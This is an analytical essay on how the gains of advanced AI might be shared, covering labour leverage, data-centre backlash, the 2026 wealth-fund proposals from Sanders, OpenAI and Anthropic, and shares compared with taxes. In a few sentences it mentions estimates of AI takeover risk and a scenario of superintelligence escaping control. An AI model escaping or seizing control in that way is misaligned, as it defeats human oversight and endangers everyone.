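Taxing AI companies' profits would not restore the connection, because the government would depend on those companies for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which people receive a basic income, public services work well and elections continue, but citizens have little influence over what the state does. Sharing the gains could therefore keep people prosperous without preserving their power to make governments keep sharing.

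Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from history. In his account, advanced economies built welfare states to ward off socialist revolution, and elites who no longer needed workers would have an incentive to undo those reforms and none to support a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

Past resource booms offer a partial precedent. In an online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a reply to critics cites the sociologist Miguel Centeno's account of nineteenth-century Peru, which exported guano, bird droppings used as fertiliser. The income let the government abolish an old tax in 1855, avoid modernising its tax system and borrow heavily. But researchers disagree about how much resource income harms government. One critic in the same discussion also argues that comparing countries such as Norway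 and Congo doesn't prove much, because they differ in too many ways.

The argument also assumes that AI will make most workers unnecessary, which is disputed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Amodei thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and the economist Anton Korinek thinks labour may become optional for the economy. If AI leaves even a few essential tasks to people, those who do them could still bargain, and might gain leverage as everything else becomes cheap.

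Some people also have political power without doing paid work. Pensioners cannot strike, but voting seems to protect them well. Western European countries spend about ten times as much on cash benefits, much of it on pensions, as on payments to people out of work. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections have worked only in states that also needed their people for other reasons, so nobody knows how well votes alone would protect citizens.

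Fear of revolt can make a ruler share even when the state does not need taxpayers. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think rulers share more widely when they face a credible threat. They compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. AI could also weaken the threat of revolt, since a government with automated surveillance and weapons might stop a revolt before it started. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that fears no revolt shares nothing.

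Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include the forces that worsen the danger but leave out the people who would resist it. He points out that people react to what they expect, as when depositors who wrongly fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Workers who expected to lose their leverage might strike, protest or vote for restrictions while they still had it. He offers historical parallels rather than evidence about AI, and his account predicts more conflict as well as more resistance.

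These arguments strengthen the case for making a bargain early, while employers and governments still need people. But a promise that depends on the threat of a strike will weaken as AI improves, so the bargain has to give people some other form of power, such as a secure vote, an enforceable legal right or property.

### Where the gains arise

A government can tax a mill on its own territory, but it may not be able to tax the gains from AI if they go to companies abroad. Carvalho expects a few companies in the United States and China to dominate AI worldwide, because they can deliver it anywhere over the internet. Suppose a country has 100,000 call-centre workers who earn $6,000 a year each and serve foreign firms. An American AI company offers those firms the same service for $100 million a year. The country loses $600 million a year in wages, the foreign firms save $500 million and the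 AI company collects $100 million. The country's government can tax neither the firms' savings nor the AI company's revenue, even if it wants to share the gains.

People in some countries might not be able to use advanced AI. Weyl and colleagues report that in mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, and that within hours the company disabled them for every customer. In an interview with Reed in June 2026, Leicht warned that countries outside the United States and China could face gradual but irreversible decline. He has also argued that fear of a rival's technological advance helped cause war between Japan and Russia in 1904 and in Europe in 1914. Easing conflict over AI would therefore require some sharing between countries, which have no common government to enforce it.

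Losses could be concentrated within countries too. The five American states that use Anthropic's Claude most account for roughly half of US usage but have only 38 per cent of the working-age population, according to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. Computer programmers and customer service staff are among the workers most exposed. However, the essay cites an argument by Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla that jobs with many different tasks are hard to automate fully, so simpler jobs may disappear first. If so, a government that prepared to compensate programmers would miss the workers who lost their jobs first.

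### Signs of conflict so far

Americans generally dislike AI, but as of mid-2026 few considered it an urgent political issue. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports a poll in which only 26 per cent of voters viewed AI positively. Among Republicans, 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, as were 51 per cent of Democrats. Brookings says opinion has turned starkly negative over the past year, far more so in the United States than in other countries. But when Fox News asked voters in an April 2026 poll to name the country's most important issue in their own words, at most 1 per cent named AI.

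*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by two percentage points and the public blames AI. In past elections, the president's party lost about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. The essay acknowledges that the two-point threshold is a guess. It also found little sign in the job figures that AI had affected employment by May 2026. Recent graduates had become more likely than other workers to be unemployed, but that change dates from late 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

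Leicht argues in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (August 2026) that even small job losses could be enough to cause a political crisis, because politicians have strong reasons to publicise them. Older steelworkers who lost their jobs could at least retire early, but early retirement would not help graduates who cannot start a career, and many voters have children of that age.

The most visible opposition so far is to data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, some of them proposing moratoriums on new data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium until strong regulations are in place.

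These protests fit the earlier evidence that people react to losses concentrated in one place, since neighbours bear the noise and disruption while most of the profits go elsewhere. They also offer a small test of sharing, as one Michigan community got an upgraded recreation centre in return for hosting a data centre. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Leicht for ChinaTalk, suggested paying every household in a host town $20,000 a year for ten years, which would cost $100 million a year in a town of 5,000 households. Leicht thinks such payments can overcome local resistance but doubts they would work at state or national level, where people oppose data centres partly because of what they represent.

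GZERO Media expected the November 2026 midterms to be the first in which AI itself was an everyday issue, touching prices, jobs and political power. But it quoted Noah Daponte-Smith, a Eurasia Group analyst, who thought AI would only be "background music" in American politics. Leicht told ChinaTalk in August that the campaign might be fairly quiet on AI, because politicians of both parties did not yet know what voters wanted. He expected them to study the results and then feel that the next Congress had to act. The polls and the protests over data centres nevertheless show people opposing AI before many of them had lost their jobs to it. Jedlička describes this kind of reaction in advance, although so far people have expressed it mostly through lawful politics.

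### Buying consent to a dangerous race

Sharing the gains might calm people whose anger could otherwise slow AI down. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggests that voters who feel shut out of a boom may prevent it. If payments satisfied them, companies and countries could keep racing to build superintelligence with less opposition. In southern Italy, European Union money reduced both protest voting and turnout, so payments may lead some people to stop taking part in politics.

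A financial stake in AI could make this worse. Leicht warns that if the government owned shares in AI developers, it would have a reason to write policy that protected their profits. His concern is competition, but the same incentive applies to safety. Suppose every adult receives $2,000 a year from shares in AI companies, and a new safety test would cut the companies' profits, and therefore the payment, by a tenth. Each voter would lose $200 right away to reduce a risk that is hard to see. Alaskans' attachment to their oil dividend suggests that many would vote against the test.

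The best reply is that the danger depends on where the money comes from. If the same $2,000 came from a tax on all companies' profits, and AI developers earned 5 per cent of those profits, the test would cost each adult only $10. Sharing also does not reliably win support, since the socialists gained votes after Bismarck's insurance passed. But the objection remains strong against any scheme that pays people only from the profits of AI developers.

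Having the companies design the scheme is also a problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published proposals for sharing AI's gains, which *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* compares to a settlement offer made by one side before negotiations have begun. The essay argues that Americans have won their major social contracts through conflict. President Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from popular movements with more radical plans, when the rich had also lost money. In an AI boom, the rich would be gaining and might feel less need to compromise. The essay argues that AI companies should instead publish data on job losses so that the people affected can negotiate for themselves. However, Germany's insurance was introduced from above and still lasted, perhaps because workers gained seats on the boards that ran it.

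### Spending the effort on safety rules instead

Politicians have limited time, and they might do more good by making direct rules on dangerous AI than by trying to improve the political climate. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites a tentative estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He estimated that the risk of an AI takeover would fall from about 45 per cent to about 7 per cent if governments had the will to act on it seriously. He has since lowered his estimate of the reduction.

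Leicht's original reply would be that governments are more likely to pass and enforce good rules when they are not also dealing with a jobs crisis. An example with invented numbers shows when this matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence is 20 per cent if politics is damaged and 10 per cent if it is healthy, and politics has a 40 per cent chance of being healthy. Suppose also that sharing the gains raises that chance to 50 per cent, and that a safety law cuts the risk by a fifth wherever it is in force.

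| Policy | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16 per cent |
| Sharing alone | 15 per cent |
| Safety law that can pass only if politics is healthy | 15.2 per cent |
| That law and sharing | 14 per cent |
| Safety law passed now, in force either way | 12.8 per cent |
| Law passed now and sharing | 12 per cent |

If a law has to wait for healthy politics, sharing the gains helps about as much as the law does. If Congress can pass the law now, the law helps far more than sharing, which fits Leicht's later view that Congress should act soon. Sharing would still reduce the risk a little further then, and it could help more if angry voters might otherwise repeal the law.

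### No second stage to prepare for

The early-sharing claim applies only if institutions have time to settle between a first change and a second. A critic of *The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerously capable, so people would probably lose control of it before unemployment became the main problem. Leicht concedes part of this objection in advance by saying that his argument does not apply if there is a rapid intelligence explosion.

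The reply in that discussion is that job losses would be irrelevant if superintelligence escaped control and killed everyone in 2027, but that this is only one possibility. A small group might use AI to seize power, or states might compete with AI while caring little about their citizens. On this view, such takeovers are easier when people have already lost their economic role.

AI's effects may also arrive in stages. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) expects several waves of economic change, each suited to different policies. Governments could also lengthen the gap between stages. Forethought suggests that safety tests before release could reduce the peak speed of progress, though probably only with international agreement.

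Suppose there is an even chance that the gap will be too short for a new scheme to help later governments. The scheme's expected benefit to them is then half what it would be if the gap were certain to be long enough. People who lose their jobs in the meantime would still receive the money, so a government might reasonably start the scheme for their sake.

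## Proposals of 2026 for sharing the gains of AI

In 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed several plans for sharing the gains of AI while most of the economy still depended on people's work. Most would create a public wealth fund like those Norway and Alaska built with oil money, but funded largely with shares in AI companies. None had become law by early December.

### Senator Sanders's bill

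The most detailed plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June. It would tax every company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, AI services or advanced robotics. The company would pay in new shares until the government's fund owned half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so a founder's 10 per cent stake would fall to 5 per cent. If the company later issued more shares, for example to its staff, it would have to issue the same number to the fund.

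A commission of seven would manage the fund. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. The commission would vote the fund's shares and send representatives to company boards to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. With exactly half the votes, it could block any decision that needed a majority but could not pass one alone.

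Sanders argues that AI is a public resource because companies built it from humanity's collective knowledge. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, called the proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). The bill would probably also face a court challenge. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes but not for taxes it collects, so judges would have to decide whether a levy of half a company's shares is more like a taking or a tax.

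By August the bill's only recorded action was referral to the Senate Finance Committee, and BillTrack50 (2026) listed a single sponsor. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it in the next one, which Democrats will control.

### The 5 per cent offer and other plans

Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Sanders that he too wanted the public to own part of AI companies but could not support a 50 per cent share. In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5 per cent stake and wanted other AI companies to do the same. The talks were at a very early stage, and no deal has followed.

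OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April, calls for a fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could hold shares in both AI companies and the wider set of firms that use AI, according to Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. OpenAI's paper also suggests relying more on taxes on capital, such as those on company profits and the largest capital gains.

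Anthropic has proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, partly to "shape the sector's behavior", a phrase that Sanders's bill quotes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that the response to AI would involve "taxes on people like me" and perhaps on AI companies in particular.

President Trump said in June that the public could become a partner in the AI companies, but he has not said how much it should own. His advisers disagree about the form public ownership should take. Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, supports a wealth fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would rather put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* reports that Vice President JD Vance prefers "pre-distribution",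 which means giving people assets that earn an income instead of cash. In February 2025, Trump ordered his departments to plan a wealth fund, but DeHaven points out that none exists and that a president cannot create one by executive order.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told a conference in May that the public needed ownership, not charity, according to NCEO. Two days later he ordered state agencies to study severance pay, employment insurance, worker ownership and universal basic capital (Governor of California, 2026). In June he called for a national fund that would take a major stake in the AI economy and spend the returns on workers who lose their jobs to automation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details* (2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide what California does with the study's results.

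### What people would receive

The sums depend on the value of the shares and on how much the fund pays out each year. These figures assume 340 million Americans.

| Fund | Value | Value per person | Yearly payment at 4 per cent | Yearly payment at 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of OpenAI alone | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 | $6 |
| 5 per cent of six large companies | $800 billion | $2,353 | $94 | $118 |
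| Half of all large AI companies | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $824 | $1,029 |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* gives the value of OpenAI's stake. The $800 billion figure, which also counts Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, is Hill and Menke's estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. The $7 trillion figure is Senator Bernie Sanders's office's estimate in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. It is probably too high, because investors would pay less for shares in a company that had to put other goals ahead of profit. Even at $7 trillion, the fund would hold about a nineteenth as much per person as Norway's, which holds more than $390,000 for each citizen according to Zuckerman (2026) in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*.

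The source of the cash is also unclear. Large technology companies pay annual dividends worth well under 1 per cent of their market value, and OpenAI and Anthropic still spend far more than they earn. At a yield of half a per cent, $7 trillion of shares would bring in $35 billion a year, a tenth of the $350 billion that Sanders wants to pay out. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell shares. The commission would therefore have to sell some by choice, press the companies for much larger dividends, or leave Congress to find the money elsewhere.

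Even the largest fund, paying out 4 per cent, would give someone who lost a $50,000 job less than a week's wages. If the whole $280 billion went to displaced workers instead, as Newsom's plan proposes, it could replace that wage for 5.6 million people. The $32 billion from Altman's version could replace it for 640,000.

Hill and Menke consider all these funds too small. They describe Altman's as one that would be used up. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while prices rose by 10 per cent a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over a decade, or roughly $410 a year for each American, and the payments would then end. Tom's Hardware instead describes yearly dividends on the Alaskan model, so it is still unclear whether the fund would be used up or would last.

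Hill and Menke would have the government borrow $200 billion a month for ten years and invest it in funds that track the whole stock market. They expect $21 trillion to remain after the government repays the $24 trillion it borrowed. Their estimate is too high. At 10 per cent annual growth, the shares would be worth about $41 trillion, not $45 trillion. If the government also borrowed to pay interest at the 4.5 per cent they mention, the debt would reach about $30 trillion. That would leave around half of what they expect, and a long slump in share prices could leave the fund worth less than the debt.

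### Shares compared with taxes

A government could instead tax AI and hand out the revenue. Growiec and colleagues compare the two approaches using a simple model in their September 2026 survey. They run no simulations and make no numerical predictions, so their results give only the direction of each effect.

In the model, every product needs both physical equipment, which includes chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. AI develops in three stages:

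1. AI is a tool, and people are still necessary for every essential task.
2. AI does some essential tasks alone, but others still need people.
3. AI does every essential task.

At each stage, most of the income goes in the long run to whatever is scarce. In the first two stages, labor remains scarce, so wages keep a stable share of national income. In the last stage, AI can think as well as anyone and companies can copy it at little cost, but they still have to build each chip and robot, so the owners of that equipment end up with nearly all the income.

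The long-run results in the table point in the same direction at every stage. The results for each tax are based on the government paying out the revenue as a basic income.

| Policy | Inequality in ownership | Inequality in income |
|---|---|---|
| Equal public shares in capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, chips or robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build chips and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
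| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on AI use, such as a charge per token | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The tax on AI use does worst in the long run because it falls on software, which earns a shrinking share of national income. If that share fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, a 20 per cent tax on it would bring in 0.2 per cent of national income instead of 2 per cent. In the short run, the tax could reduce inequality more than a tax on capital, because AI ownership is so concentrated. A company with a monopoly on the best model could also charge far more than the cost of copying it, so revenue from a tax on its sales might take longer to shrink.

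A capital tax and a public fund can give people the same income. Suppose AI does all the work and average income from capital is $100,000 a year. A 30 per cent tax, shared equally, would pay $30,000 to someone who owned nothing. A fund that owned 30 per cent of the capital would pay the same. The schemes differ in how they might fail. Owners can hide taxable income or move it abroad. A fund already has its shares, but a government short of money could sell them.

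Compensation may also have to come from different people at different times. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, an AI monopoly's profits are at first too small to cover displaced workers' losses, so the government also has to tax well-paid workers who build AI. Later, the profits alone are large enough.

The right tax on those well-paid workers depends on the goal. Suppose there are as many engineers as clerks, earning 100 and 50, and AI changes their wages to 130 and 40, then to 200 and 30, then to 500 and 20. If the government promised only to prevent losses, it could return clerks to 50 by taxing engineers at about 8 per cent, then 10, then 6. If it promised to share growth by keeping clerks' income at half of engineers' after-tax income, the tax would have to rise from about 13 per cent to 23 and then 31.

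For countries that buy their AI from abroad, Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base each company's contribution to a fund on its sales in the country, so that companies would contribute where their customers are instead of where they have their headquarters. In India, the government could take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a domestic company, in return for public support, according to reports mentioned by Kalash (2026) in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* That may give the public a share in Indian AI, but not in the gains that foreign companies make in India.

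### What would remain

The early-sharing claim depends on whether a scheme leaves behind something that a later government can use.

| Scheme | Tax base | Register of citizens | Entitlement | Public voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | A single payment in shares | Only if Congress chooses direct payments | Weak | Strong |
| Altman's 5 per cent | None | Only if the fund pays dividends | Undecided | Weak |
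| Shares in Trump Accounts | None | Accounts for children | Strong | None |
| Newsom's national fund | None | Records of displaced workers | Undecided | Undecided |
| Tax on capital with a basic income | Lasting | Yes | Strong if law fixes the payment | None |
| Tax on AI use with a basic income | Shrinking | Yes | Weak once revenue falls | None |

Besides its single payment, Sanders's bill would require anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI products or services to report the purchase to the tax authorities, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The records would show officials where the money in the industry went, and a later government could use them to tax it.

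The bill would not entitle anyone to a payment, although Sanders's office promises to guarantee that AI's benefits will improve everyone's life. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year. Congress would still have to vote for the money and could spend it on housing or health care instead, so the payment would be about as secure as Alaska's dividend.

A share in a personal account is much harder to take away, because it is private property. But owners would notice every fall in its price, and Americans who lost money on war bonds punished the party in power. The swings could be large. The government's shares in the chip maker Intel cost $8.9 billion in 2025, rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. A fund that paid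 out a fixed percentage of its average value over several years would soften such falls, but Sanders's bill averages over only one year.

The bill's strongest feature, its public voice in company decisions, depends on a commission that the president does not control. Under the bill, a president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. CEPR, a progressive think tank in Washington, argues that this kind of protection no longer works, because the Supreme Court has ruled that Trump can put anyone he wants in charge of any agency except the Federal Reserve. If CEPR is right, the fund would give him half the votes in every large AI company. Published voting records and legislative control of the money would limit him, but would not stop him from replacing the commission.

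### A state that owns what it regulates

The main objection to all the share schemes is Leicht's, that ownership gives a government a reason to protect AI companies' profits. DeHaven points out that the government buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. He told CBS News in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* that ownership gives the government, as referee, "a personal stake in the teams".

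The temptation grows with the size of the stake. Suppose a safety rule lowered the value of every AI company by a tenth. A government with 5 per cent of OpenAI would lose about $4 billion, which is small next to a federal budget of trillions. A fund that owned half of all the large companies would lose $700 billion, and every American's payment would shrink by a tenth.

Taxes already create some of the same temptation, because the federal government collects 21 per cent of companies' taxable profits and so gains when AI companies do well. Shares in a single developer would add another, because the government would also gain if that developer beat its rivals. Taking equal stakes in all of them, as both Altman and Sanders propose, would remove the reason to favour one. The government would still have a reason to protect the industry as a whole, and as an owner of every competitor it might welcome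 higher prices. Sanders's bill tries to prevent this by forbidding the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors.

The objection already has some practical importance under the Trump administration. The government holds stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute analysis cited by CBS News, and Democrats in Congress worry that nothing stops these stakes from influencing permits and other decisions. Trump said in November that he would have loved a stake in Nvidia but did not want to be sued. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) points out that the government also sets the export controls that affect Nvidia's sales abroad. As a shareholder, it would lose money each time it refused to let the company sell chips to a rival country. So far this is evidence of a risk, but it does not show that a stake has changed any regulator's decision.

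According to a summary of the argument, Kalash would reduce the risk by putting small stakes with limited votes into a separate fund, with strict barriers between the fund's managers and the regulators. This would stop a minister from phoning a regulator on the fund's behalf, but politicians could still worry about the payments, and the public would get little of the say that Sanders wants it to have.

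Sanders's bill takes the opposite approach by changing the owner's goals. The owner's representatives could put public safety ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it. Such an owner might restrain a company in ways an outside regulator could not, because it would see plans before the company carried them out. But the commission would also have to keep the fund solvent, and its members would know that voters expected a payment.

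A fund could also spread its money more widely, as OpenAI's paper suggests. Norway's fund avoids much of the problem by investing only abroad, where its government does not write the rules. An American AI fund could not do the same, because most of the leading companies are American. Even an ordinary fund of large American companies would depend heavily on AI. Zuckerman notes that seven technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of the largest listed firms. If a rule cut the value of those seven companies by a tenth, such a fund would lose about 3 per cent.

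The U.S. government could gain a say in AI companies' decisions without taking a share of their profits. Under a 2025 deal, it holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A golden share in an AI developer could let it veto the release of dangerous models, and taxes could raise the money separately.

Selling permits would combine the two. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which countries agree to cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. Tightening the cap would raise the price of each permit, so a government that did so might lose little revenue or even gain some. Of these ideas, this plan comes closest to creating an office that could later help govern superintelligence, but it needs an international agreement that does not exist.

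### Shares as insurance

Critics suspect that the companies are offering shares to protect themselves. Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* describes close ties to the government as political protection for OpenAI before it sells shares to the public. It also warns that a government that owned part of a failing AI company would be tempted to rescue it. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund's money for rescues, but Congress could still use other money.

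Giving up a 5 per cent stake, worth $42.6 billion, could be cheap insurance for OpenAI against a strict law. If such a law would cut the company's value by 30 per cent, or about $256 billion, the gift would pay for itself by making the law 17 percentage points less likely. News of the offer came days after the government had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, which added to the suspicion. But Altman had first raised the idea with Trump in 2025, so the delay cannot have prompted it.

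A company can offer shares for both good and selfish reasons, but what it gets in return matters more than its motive. Kalash openly includes political cover among the benefits to companies, and sees nothing wrong with that if regulators stay independent. Private negotiation does little to protect that independence, because each side can ask for favours that never appear in the contract. If Congress set one rate by law for every company above a certain size, the shares would no longer be a gift that a company could trade for gentler treatment.
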